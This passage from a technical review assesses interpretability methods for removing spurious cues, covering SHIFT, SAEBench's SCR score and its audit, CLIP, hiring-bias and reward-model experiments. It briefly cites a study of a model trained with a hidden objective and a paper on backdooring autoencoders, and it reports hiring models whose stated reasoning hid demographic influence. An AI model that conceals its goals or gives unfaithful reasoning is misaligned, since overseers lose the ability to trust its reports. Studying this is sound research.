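Marks agreed with the main criticism, that a simple method with the same information can match SHIFT on this task. He distinguished between testing whether a method works as intended and testing whether it beats simpler ones. On the first question, the ablations could have left enough gender information for the retrained probe to relearn the gender rule, but they didn't. On the second, he accepted that the word-deletion result refutes the claim that SHIFT beats simpler methods.

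Marks thinks people often underrate the second question. He says SHIFT may have worked on the biographies only because it was more or less equivalent to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever word deletion fails. He therefore finds it a bit shaky to argue that word deletion will obviously fail on subtler cues while there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail on them. He sees "very weak evidence" against the equivalence in the results without embedding features, on Pythia and on Gemma-2-2B, and wants someone to compare the two methods on other tasks, perhaps product reviews.

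This reading seems right, and it is more critical of SHIFT than his defence of the biography task elsewhere. On that task, SHIFT hasn't met his own standard of beating methods that don't use interpretability.

The task's simplicity was partly deliberate. Marks has said that he picked the project by asking what people could already do with small amounts of insight into a model. That is a sensible way to get a first demonstration, but if a task needs little insight, simply deleting a list of words also has a good chance of working.

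The researcher who ran the deletion experiment blames the dataset for the result and doesn't think it shows that SHIFT is a bad method. The post argues that researchers should put more effort into choosing which concepts to separate. It suggests trying to separate doing what a person wants from doing what looks good to that person, since no list of words would distinguish them.

### Casper's assessment

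Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher and frequent critic of interpretability work, assessed SHIFT in 2024, before the word-deletion results appeared. He sorts interpretability research into five tiers of rigour: pontification, basic science, toy demonstrations, useful engineering, and a net benefit to safety. He says he expected to find flaws in the paper but ended up thinking it was "pretty great".

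He nevertheless put SHIFT in the third tier, arguably near the top, because it fixed a known gender bias in a very small model. A method reaches the fourth tier only if it does something useful better than other machine-learning techniques. The word-deletion result keeps SHIFT out of the fourth tier, at least on this task, but doesn't affect its place in the third.

Casper liked the demonstration partly because it needed no disambiguating labels, but word deletion doesn't need them either. He also thought it resembled realistic debugging, where the people testing a model may not know in advance what they are looking for. That would be an advantage over word deletion.

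### Can SHIFT reveal a cue that nobody has noticed?

Deleting gendered words requires someone to suspect gender first. Marks mentions, as a more minor advantage of SHIFT, that it doesn't require this suspicion. The biography experiment couldn't test that advantage, because Marks and colleagues had introduced the gender confound themselves.

The closest thing to a blind test is Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams, who knew nothing about the objective or the training, to look for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. This is decent evidence that people can use a set of tools that includes autoencoders to find an unknown problem, but much weaker evidence about what the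 autoencoders added. The test also involved neither a classifier nor SHIFT.

A blind test of SHIFT would also need a simple baseline. Someone could train a classifier on word counts from the ambiguous biographies, list the words with the largest weights, and cross out those that have nothing to do with nursing or academia. This applies SHIFT's reading step to words and, like SHIFT, doesn't require anyone to suspect gender beforehand. "She" and "he" would probably be near the top of the list.

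The test could use two groups of judges, one sorting features and the other sorting words, and compare the resulting classifiers on the balanced set. The two groups might well tie on the biographies. SHIFT would have a better chance of winning with a cue that isn't tied to particular words, such as sarcasm or flattery, if the autoencoder had a feature for it.

### Asking a language model to do the classification

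A developer can skip the confounded training data by asking a language model for the person's profession without giving it any labelled examples, which is called *zero-shot* classification. The confounded labels then can't mislead the model, though it may still have learned stereotypes from its general training text.

Researchers have been deleting gendered words from the corpus for years. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) removed names and pronouns and had models choose among five occupations. The more recent results below are for all 28 occupations, and none is for a balanced set of nurses and professors.

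*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested 16 open models with 0.36 to 9 billion parameters on 30,000 biographies. The smallest, SmolLM2-360M, got 13.9% right, which is worse than answering "professor" every time (30.0%). Qwen2.5-0.5B got 47.1%. Pythia-70M, the model SHIFT repaired, is smaller still and isn't trained to follow instructions, so prompting it would probably fail. A developer who wants to use this baseline needs a better model.

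Larger models do better. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama-3.1 reached 72.4% accuracy overall, with 69.2% for men and 76.4% for women. The most accurate of several existing bias-reduction methods tested in the paper reached 77.1%, but the difference between men and women changed little. With one method, Prefix Prompting, accuracy rose slightly but the gap in true positive rate grew from 6.1 to 7.3 points.

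Gender stereotypes do affect language models' answers. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) gave a model the same biographies with different first names. The model tended to misclassify pastors with strongly feminine names and dietitians with masculine ones. It might also misclassify male nurses.

These figures are weak evidence of how well a current model would separate nurses from professors. Choosing between two very different professions is far easier than choosing among 28, some of which overlap, and the models in these tests are small by current standards. A strong model would probably match the oracle's 93%, and any remaining bias would probably be small compared with the original probe's. This is a guess until somebody runs the test, which would take an afternoon.

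Such a result would count against SHIFT only if the rules allow a large instruction-following model, which is a considerable extra resource. The rules don't matter to a developer who only wants a working classifier. If the large model is too expensive to run on every biography, the developer can have it label a few hundred unlabelled ones, including some of male nurses, and train a small probe on those labels.

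### Writing the missing biographies

A developer can also create the missing groups by using a program or a language model to rewrite each female nurse's biography as a male nurse's and each male professor's as a female professor's, keeping the profession labels. Gender and profession are then uncorrelated in the combined set of originals and copies, which is used for training. In the toy example, the copies would flip the sign of gender and change nothing else, so gender would no longer predict the label and training would produce the intended 84.1% rule.

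The crudest version swaps words from a list. De-Arteaga and colleagues used it to test their occupation classifiers, not to train them. They removed first names from biographies and swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she". Predictions changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word-counting classifier, 12.2% with averaged word vectors and 4.6% with the neural network. Some changes corrected mistakes. For example, a classifier mislabelled a female rapper as a model, but labelled her correctly when her biography used male pronouns.

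A word swap leaves "husband" and "mother of two" in place, and these would still indicate nursing in every training example that contains them. A language model can change such phrases too, and can supply a plausible new name. In 2024, GPT-3.5-Turbo cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, rewriting ten thousand biographies of median length, each with a 100-token instruction, would cost about two dollars.

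Checking the results takes longer. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), a study of how names affect hiring recommendations, rewrote 560 biographies in gender-neutral language and checked them all by hand. The study audited models, so it doesn't show how well a classifier trained on rewritten text would perform. Checking matters for training too, because a model that rewrites a nurse's biography to make the nurse male might also make him sound more senior or more technical, and the classifier could then learn a new spurious cue from the rewriting.

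## Benchmarks that repeat the test across tasks and autoencoders

The biography experiment covered one cue and one pair of professions, and people had to inspect every feature. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) automated the test to run it on many tasks and autoencoders. Until then, researchers had mostly compared autoencoder designs by how closely they reproduce a model's activations and how few features they need. Neither measure tests whether an autoencoder has a separate feature for anything a person cares about. The new score, *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR), measures how much of a classifier's lost accuracy returns when a program ablates the features for the cue. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for autoencoders, includes SCR as one of its eight evaluations.

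### How the score works

The SCR score in SAEBench is an average over eight tasks. Four use Bias in Bios, where the intended signal is profession and the cue is gender. The profession pairs are professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, and attorney and teacher. The other four use Amazon reviews, where the intended signal is the product category and the cue is whether the review is positive or negative. The category pairs are books and CDs, software and electronics, pet supplies and office products, and industrial goods and toys. An ambiguous set for books and CDs might contain only positive reviews of books and negative reviews of CDs.

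For each task, the program does the following:

1. It trains a linear probe on the ambiguous set. This is the biased probe.
2. It trains another linear probe to predict the cue.
3. It ranks the autoencoder's features by how much they contribute to the cue probe and picks the top $N$.
4. It sets those features to zero and measures the biased probe's accuracy on the balanced set, without retraining it.

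A feature's contribution to the cue probe is

$$I_i = (v_i \cdot w)\,\big(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-}\big),$$

where $v_i$ is the feature's direction, $w$ holds the cue probe's weights, and $\bar f_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar f_i^{\,-}$ are the feature's average activations on texts with and without the cue. Suppose a feature for "she" has $v_i \cdot w = 0.5$ and an average activation of 3.0 in women's biographies and 0.2 in men's. Its contribution is 1.4. A feature for commas that averages 4.0 in both contributes nothing, whatever its direction. SHIFT had to approximate such effects with gradients, but here the probe reads the edited layer directly, so the simple product is enough.

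The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

All three accuracies are for the intended signal on the balanced set. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the repaired probe does as well as the oracle. The table shows the best results Karvonen and colleagues got in 2024 with any of their autoencoders.

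| Model and pair | Profession accuracy, before and after | Gender accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor and nurse | 72% → 91% | 77% → 52% |
| Pythia-70M, architect and journalist | 63% → 88% | 86% → 53% |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor and nurse | 86% → 65% | 64% → 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect and journalist | 80% → 55% | 69% → 94% |

In the first row, ablation gained 19 points. If the oracle gets 93%, as it did in the original SHIFT experiment on the same model, the largest possible gain is 21 points and the score is 19/21, or 0.90. With an oracle at 95%, the score would be 0.83. By the same formula, SHIFT's original result on Pythia-70M scores 0.86 before retraining.

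The two Gemma rows report the reverse test, in which the team ablated the *profession* features to improve accuracy on gender. They did this because Gemma's probes had mostly learned profession, which left little gender bias to remove. This is a legitimate test of an autoencoder, since the procedure works the same way whichever property is treated as the cue. But it means that part of the 2024 evidence for "removing spurious correlations" comes from damaging a fairly good profession classifier.

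The team also chose pairs of classes for which the biased probe scored at least 60% on both properties. If a probe has learned almost nothing about the intended signal, it has almost no useful information left once the cue is ablated, so every autoencoder gets about the same low score. This selection is sensible for comparing autoencoders, but it excludes the most biased classifiers, which a developer would most want to repair.

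### Choosing features with labels for the cue

SCR uses labels that isolate the cue, which SHIFT did not allow. Training the cue probe requires gender labels from data in which gender and profession aren't perfectly correlated, because a gender probe trained on the ambiguous set would just be the biased probe again. A developer who had these labels could run LEACE on them and wouldn't need an autoencoder.

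So SCR is an automatic version of the feature skyline from the first experiment, as Karvonen and colleagues note. It tests whether the autoencoder has features that can be ablated to remove the cue, but not whether a person could find those features by inspecting them, which was the step that tested interpretability in SHIFT.

The 2024 paper also tested a version closer to the original. It ranked features by their contribution to the biased probe, which is trained using only ambiguous labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged which features were unrelated to the intended signal. For each feature, Claude was given five passages of web text where the feature was most active and the five tokens it promoted most, and rated how strongly the feature related to each concept from 0 to 4. Claude often gave 0 to features that had some connection, so any score of 1 or more counted as related.

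To check the judge, the team labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the judge's prompt where its ratings differed from theirs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. This agreement is only moderate, even though the team had tuned the prompt to improve it and gender and profession are among the easiest concepts to judge.

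Scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81 across autoencoders. The team therefore considered the faster method a good substitute, and SAEBench dropped the judge to avoid its cost and possible biases. But a correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variation in one score unexplained by the other. The faster method can distinguish a good autoencoder from a terrible one, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two similar ones.

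SCR also edits a single autoencoder at one layer, while SHIFT edited the embeddings and many places after them. Converting the 2024 results on embedding features, described in the previous section, into scores with the oracle again at 93% would give 0.79 for ablating features at the embeddings alone and 0.85 for ablating them everywhere. Older autoencoders on the main stream of layers 3 and 4 would score 0.59, while one newer TopK autoencoder at layer 4 would score 0.91.

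High scores on the benchmark therefore don't require the embeddings. The Amazon tasks are a better test of whether features capture more than single words, because people express approval in far more ways than they express gender. Marks had suggested comparing SHIFT with word deletion on product reviews. SAEBench doesn't make that comparison, because it mainly scores autoencoders against one another.

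### What SAEBench found

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders for SAEBench on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. The autoencoders cover seven designs, three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features) and a range of sparsity levels. After setup, SCR takes about six minutes per autoencoder. The team computed it for several values of $N$ between 5 and 500 and based the main results on $N = 20$, which is few enough features for a person to inspect.

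On Gemma-2-2B, the oldest design, which uses a plain ReLU activation function, got the lowest SCR scores. *Matryoshka* autoencoders, which train several dictionaries nested inside one another, got the highest. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own, so it needs features for broad concepts, and the larger ones add detail. The team reports that this design led by 30 to 40% on SCR and a related measure. It was slightly worse than some other designs at reproducing activations, so the older measures would have ranked a different design first.

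For most designs, SCR fell as the dictionary grew. The team attributes this to *feature splitting*. A small dictionary might have one feature for women, while a large one has separate features for "she", female names and mothers, so ablating 20 features removes less of the concept. A related problem is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature fails to fire on some examples because a more specific feature fires instead. Matryoshka autoencoders generally improved with size, as expected if nesting prevents splitting.

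In 2024 the newer designs scored best at moderate sparsity, with 20 to 100 features active per token on average. SAEBench recommends 50 to 150 active features as a compromise across all its measures.

The Matryoshka advantage didn't appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a small model represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work. They may be right, but then the benchmark's main finding about SCR rests on one layer of one model.

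SAEBench also includes *Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP), which doesn't need a confounded dataset. It trains one probe per class, for example for accountants, architects and attorneys, ablates the features most important for one class, and checks which probes suffer. If $A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after ablating the features for class $i$, then

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

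If ablating the accountant features makes the accountant probe drop 30 points and the other probes drop 2 points on average, the accountants' contribution to the score is 0.28.

### Chanin's audit

David Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, later audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) and advises researchers to avoid SCR and TPP. The paper came out in May 2026, and ICML lists it for that year.

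#### Repeating the measurement

Chanin took a public Gemma-2-2B autoencoder with about 65,000 features and ran each evaluation on it five times, changing only the random seed. He then did the same for three other public autoencoders. The table gives the mean SCR, with the standard deviation in brackets as a percentage of the mean.

| Features ablated | Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 features | Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 features | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
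|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.114 (4.4%) | 0.215 (3.6%) | 0.092 (5.8%) | 0.079 (9.0%) |
| 10 | 0.174 (4.4%) | 0.287 (3.0%) | 0.128 (4.2%) | 0.121 (4.6%) |
| 20 | 0.263 (3.2%) | 0.363 (3.1%) | 0.181 (2.2%) | 0.163 (3.2%) |
| 50 | 0.349 (4.7%) | 0.410 (5.3%) | 0.231 (3.3%) | 0.182 (2.8%) |
| 100 | 0.364 (4.5%) | 0.347 (6.2%) | 0.250 (3.3%) | 0.227 (3.1%) |
| 500 | 0.351 (6.2%) | 0.302 (12%) | 0.222 (27%) | 0.241 (2.8%) |

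A variation of 4% can matter because differences between autoencoders are often small too. If two autoencoders are scored once each, their scores must differ by more than about 3.93 standard deviations to be significantly different at the 95% level. The multiplier is this large partly because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For the 65,000-feature autoencoder, the threshold is 0.031 with ten features ablated and 0.086 with 500.

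SAEBench's larger findings probably hold despite this. A margin of 30% on a score of about 0.3 is 0.09, roughly three times the smaller threshold. The table also shows an effect of dictionary size, with the smaller Gemma dictionary scoring 0.11 higher when ten features are ablated. But this depends on using the same $N$ for both dictionaries. The larger one has four times as many features, and when four times as many are ablated, it scores higher, with 0.263 for 20 features against 0.215 for five. The smaller dictionary still has the higher peak, 0.410 against 0.364. This is only one pair of autoencoders, so it doesn't settle how size affects SCR.

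TPP is much noisier. With ten features ablated, its mean on the 65,000-feature autoencoder was 0.025 and the variation 39%.

#### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also trained four autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them during training. Two were Matryoshka autoencoders and two used the BatchTopK design, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch. With 500 features ablated, SCR fell as training went on. With ten ablated, it fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

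His conclusion that the score makes an untrained autoencoder look better than a trained one goes too far, because he measured the decline only after the first 100 million tokens. His random autoencoder, tuned to have a normal number of active features, had an SCR of −0.002. In the 2024 experiments, SCR rose on average during training and reached 85% of its final value within the first 20 million tokens. So the score seems to rise quickly at first and then, for some designs, decline slowly.

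The slow decline might be accurate. Chanin assumes that more training makes an autoencoder better, which is true by most measures, but if features keep splitting during training, the autoencoder gets worse at holding a broad concept in ten features. Matryoshka autoencoders, which are meant to resist splitting, didn't show this decline with ten features ablated. That is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

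#### Different seeds, different winners

Chanin's results bear on whether SCR can guide small design choices. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random seeds. With 5, 10 or 50 features ablated, each seed had a different best variant. As he points out, this would happen 38% of the time if each seed's best variant were random, so it is more an illustration than evidence.

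The breakdown of the variation is better evidence. With ten features ablated, only 9% of the variation in SCR came from the choice of variant, which is about what noise alone would produce. Another 45% came from the training seed and 46% from the point in training when he measured it. By contrast, the order of the variants by reconstruction error was the same for all three training seeds. Perhaps the four variants are equally good at isolating concepts, in which case there is no best one for a score to identify. Either way, if a researcher trained each variant once and reported the best SCR, the result would mostly reflect chance.

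#### Comparison with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin used synthetic activations, which a program generates by adding a few directions from a known list of 16,384. He trained 35 autoencoders on these activations, matched each learned direction to a true one, and used the average similarity as a measure of quality. He then compared the ranking by quality with the ranking by SCR using rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

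| Features ablated | Rank correlation between SCR and true quality |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 |
| 50 | −0.31 |
| 100 | −0.15 |
| 500 | −0.64 |

Better autoencoders tend to get lower scores when many features are ablated. Even with only ten features ablated, a perfect autoencoder, built from the true directions, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

The fixed number of ablations probably explains this. The perfect autoencoder represents the synthetic cue with one or two features, so at least eight of the ten features that the program ablates represent something else, and the probe may need some of them. Suppose one autoencoder has two features for gender and another spreads gender evenly over 40. Ablating ten features removes all of the cue from the first and a quarter of it from the second, so the first should score higher. Ablating 50 removes the whole cue from both, but it also removes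 48 other features from the first and only ten from the second, so the second can score higher.

If that is the reason, the problem begins at a different $N$ for each dictionary. The synthetic autoencoders have 4,096 features, so ablating 50 removes 1.2% of the dictionary, a larger share than ablating 500 out of 65,000. The correlation was still positive at 20, the number SAEBench uses for its main results, although Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting. He also found correlations from −0.10 to +0.90 on three variants of the synthetic data, but he trained only five autoencoders for each variant, so these correlations can vary a lot by chance.

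### Ranking autoencoders and removing cues

The audit undermines SCR as a way to rank autoencoders. Whether ablating features removes cues is a separate question, because SCR can be low even when a cue is completely removed. On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT without retraining would have an SCR of only 0.30, although the gender bias was practically gone, and retraining would raise the score to 1.00. SCR is measured without retraining, so a badly placed threshold lowers the score as if the cue were still there.

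A person also doesn't have to ablate a fixed number of features. Someone who finds two features for gender can ablate only those two, which would avoid the problem that makes good autoencoders look bad at large $N$.

The audit itself contains some evidence that ablation has a real effect. Chanin took a working autoencoder and shuffled its directions, so that each feature still fired on the right tokens but wrote the wrong vector. SCR fell from 0.208 to −0.002. Two versions of *sparse probing*, which test how well a few features can classify texts, gave nearly the same results before and after the shuffle, because they never use the directions. Chanin found one of these versions, with 113 tasks, to be the most reliable measure. It ranks similar autoencoders better than SCR does, but it can't show that an intervention works.

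None of the four public autoencoders closed more than 41% of the gap to the oracle, even with cue labels to pick the features. Some of the shortfall must be due to the missing retraining step, but nobody has measured how much. So for now, the SCR results are only weak evidence that SHIFT would work as well on the other seven tasks as it did on nurses and professors.

### Use of the score since the audit

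*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, comes closest to a published reply to the audit. It accepts that SCR and TPP are flawed partly because of what they reward, not just because they are noisy. It also points out that Matryoshka autoencoders still lead on SAEBench's measure of feature absorption, which the audit didn't cover, and on its RAVEL disentanglement score, which passed the audit. RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact about a city or person without changing the others. So the SAEBench evidence for the Matryoshka design doesn't depend on SCR.

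Researchers continue to use SCR, with varying justification. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, study what happens to autoencoders when a language model trains repeatedly on its own output. They rely mainly on sparse probing, with SCR and TPP as complementary evidence. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses both scores to check whether an autoencoder still seems to work after an attacker has altered its directions. The shuffling result makes this a reasonable choice, though noise could hide a slight deterioration. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) instead compares autoencoders on RAVEL and the 113-task version of sparse probing, as Chanin advises.

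*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), from the same month as the audit, raises a different objection, that SCR may favour TopK designs. SCR removes a feature by setting it to zero. In TopK designs, zero clearly means that the concept is absent, but in other designs it may not.

The formula is also easy to misread. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates it with a biased classifier at 95% and an oracle at 75%, apparently because it takes the 95% from biased data. An ablation that lowered accuracy from 95% to 75% would then get a perfect score of 1. The formula makes sense only if all the accuracies come from the balanced set, where the oracle should be more accurate than the biased classifier.

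The SCR score also becomes unreliable when the classifier isn't biased. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) tried SCR on the Waterbirds photographs, but the three vision models in the study hadn't learned the link between bird and background, and the score was too noisy to use. If the biased probe gets 90% and the oracle 92%, a change of one point in accuracy moves the score by 0.5.

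## Experiments on other models and tasks

SAEBench repeats the test on biographies and product reviews. Researchers have also removed unwanted cues from image models, hiring assistants and reward models, and have tried to build better classifiers from SAE features. Most of these experiments differ from SHIFT in important ways. A study repeats the original test only if it uses no disambiguating data and a person (or a model standing in for one) chooses what to remove based on what it represents. The result also means little unless it is compared with a decent simple baseline.

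### Attention heads in CLIP

An experiment on images in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) inspired SHIFT. It used CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into vectors and learns to put each image near its caption. CLIP can classify a photograph without labelled examples by finding the class description ("An image of a...") whose vector is closest to the photograph's.

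CLIP's image vector is the sum of contributions from its layers, and each attention layer's contribution is the sum of contributions from its *heads*, units that each gather information from across the image in their own way. Nearly all the direct contribution comes from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in total in the middle-sized of the three models tested.

To find out what a head represents, the team started with 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. An algorithm picks the description whose vector accounts for the most variation in the head's output, removes that part of the output, and repeats. For one head, it picked "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station", so the head seems to represent locations. For another, it picked descriptions of arches, triangles and ovals.

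The team read these lists, labelled the heads by hand, and replaced each location head's contribution with its average. They then classified the Waterbirds photographs, where the background is the spurious cue. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Edit | ViT-B-16 (smallest) | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Random heads ablated | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
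| Location heads ablated | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The random row shows the best of five attempts at ablating ten random heads, which is a fairly generous baseline. Ablating the location heads beat it by 15 points on the middle model but only about 5 or 6 on the others, and the largest model stayed below 50%. Last-layer retraining on balanced data does far better on Waterbirds, though with a different network.

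Gandelsman and colleagues used no labelled photographs, so they had no disambiguating labels. But nobody had trained CLIP on a confounded set. Its bias came from general pretraining, and the class names already specified that the task was about birds. The comparison also omits an obvious alternative that doesn't require looking at any attention heads. A developer could take the difference between CLIP's vectors for "a lake" and "a forest" and remove that direction from every image's vector, because CLIP puts text and images in the same space.

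*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) raises a problem with labelling heads by hand. Some parts of CLIP represent the background alone, while others represent the association between a background and a kind of bird, and respond to both the bird and the background. The second kind is the image version of the "female nurse" feature discussed earlier. A list of general descriptions may not show which kind a head is.

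### Hiring decisions and stereotypes

SHIFT edits a language model and then fits a small probe on top. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to training the language model itself. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, ablates chosen directions while the model trains on multiple-choice questions with a spurious cue. Training can't use those directions to reduce the error, so it has to fit the answers some other way, ideally the intended one. This is close to SHIFT's optional fourth step, except that the whole model can change.

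In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied a more practical problem, hiring bias. They showed language models real CVs from the IT sector and asked whether to interview the candidate, changing only the name to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

These instructions worked in a plain setting, where interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than about 2 percentage points in the four open models. The researchers then added the name, location and culture page of a real company. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning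 never mentioned race or gender, even on 63 CVs where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the demographic signal did.

To fix this, Karvonen and Marks took a separate set of synthetic prompts with known race and gender. For each attribute, they subtracted one group's average activation from the other's, rescaled the result, and got a direction $u$ of length one. If $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups along $u$, the edit to an activation $v$ is

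$$v' = v - (u \cdot v - b)\,u.$$

Suppose the two groups' activations average 2 and 6 along the race direction. The edit sets that component to 4 for everyone, at every token and layer. Setting it to zero instead badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. It also helped when the CVs had no names and only mentioned an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse (historically Black colleges) or at Georgetown or Emory.

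The edit clearly beat prompting. But despite the paper's title, this is hardly interpretability by Marks's definition, because labels on synthetic text determine the direction and nobody has to interpret anything inside the model. The method is concept erasure with a direction taken from other text, which is one of the less demanding alternatives to SHIFT. The study is quite good evidence for that alternative, since the direction found on synthetic prompts also worked on real CVs.

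The word-deletion baseline is also missing, and no method could have beaten it in the main experiment. If two CVs differ only in the name, deleting the name makes them identical and the gap zero. This objection is weaker for the college experiment, because a developer may not want to delete a candidate's education.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, did use SAE features. They wanted to know whether ablation can reduce a model's stereotypes about professions without damaging its ability to recognise the race or gender that a name suggests. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or professions and asked it to attach a label to each. Names have a correct label in their data, and the model got 87.3% right for gender and 94.9% for race. Professions don't, so for these the measure of bias was how far the model's labels were from an even split:

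$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}.$$

$P(c)$ is the share of answers in category $c$, and $R(c)$ is the reference share. For race and gender, $R(c)$ is the same for every category. For a third task, the education each profession needs, $R(c)$ comes from US labour statistics.

Features were chosen by formula, without anyone having to inspect them first. One version took the 100 features per layer with the largest effect on the answer, estimated with the same kind of attribution as SHIFT. Another took those that correlated best with the demographic labels. Ablating the attribution features for names and gender cut gender bias in professions by 6.1% and improved name recognition by 0.8%. Ablating the equivalent features for race cut bias by 34.2% but also reduced recognition by 2.1%.

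The 6.1% reduction in KL divergence is small. If a model labels 90% of nurses as women, it brings this down to about 89%. The 34.2% reduction for race is more substantial. If a model gives 70% of its answers to one of the four races and splits the rest evenly, this reduction brings the 70% down to about 61%. The average also combines different effects across professions. The labels for engineers and sheriffs moved towards an even split, while those for janitors and carpenters moved away from it.

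On education, ablating the attribution features *increased* bias by 75.5%, because the model started answering "Bachelor's" for almost everything, including counsellors, for whom it had mostly said "Master's". Ablating the correlation features reduced bias by 30.7% on the same task. A developer with only an ambiguous set would not have the test set needed to find out which selection rule to use.

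Shan and Mueller also report that the most influential features were active on formal, technical and academic language, so someone sorting features by hand, as in SHIFT, would have had little reason to connect them with race or gender. The result therefore suggests that SAE features can partly separate a stereotype from related knowledge, but not that a person could find the right features by inspecting them. The experiments mainly compare ways of choosing SAE features, so they don't show whether a simple instruction or erasure would work as well.

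### Formatting, length and flattery in reward models

A *reward model* scores answers to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train language models. It learns from human preferences, so if people tend to prefer long or nicely formatted answers, it may reward length and formatting even when they don't improve the answer. Language models trained on its scores then learn to write longer, more formatted answers. Developers face this spurious-cue problem in practice, although the cue and the intended signal are only partly confounded.

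In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ablated SAE features for Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one with Markdown and one without. They used these pairs to select ten features whose activation rose strongly and consistently with the formatting, all from the first ten layers of the model. The passages that activate these features are consistent with the selection. For example, one feature is active on the asterisks that mark bold text.

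The experiment used RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one. The accuracies below are averages over six reward models.

| RM-Bench split | Which answer has better formatting | Before | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | the correct one | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal | neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard | the incorrect one | 46.2% | 53.5% |

If formatting had no influence and the answers differed in no other way, the three scores would be about the same. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 42 points to 30, so most of the bias remained after the ablation. In a smaller test, adding polite phrases to the incorrect answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and ablating politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

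Sun and colleagues conclude that sparse features are a prerequisite for this kind of repair, because a version without an SAE reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. But that version is a poor baseline because it subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain activations from *every* answer. If the rest of the model were linear, this would lower all the scores equally and leave the rankings unchanged. In practice it seems to have made the models behave strangely. One scored 20.8% on Easy and 81.5% on Hard, so it now strongly preferred plain answers. Projecting out the direction, or using LEACE, would have been a fairer comparison.

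An even simpler method is to strip the Markdown from both answers before scoring them. Every pair would then be more like those in the Normal split, where the unedited models average 74%. The Hard pairs may differ in other ways, such as length, so the real figure could be lower, but it would have to be more than 20 points lower to fall below 53.5%.

Length and flattery are harder to strip out. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, target length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), among other attributes. They leave the network alone and edit only $w$, the weights that turn its final activations into a score. Someone first lists the attributes. An SAE-like network then learns one coordinate for each, with supervision from natural differences between answers and from rewrites that, for example, make an answer longer or shorter. If $C$ is the covariance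 between the activations and an attribute's coordinate, the edit is

$$w' = w - \lambda\, \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\, C.$$

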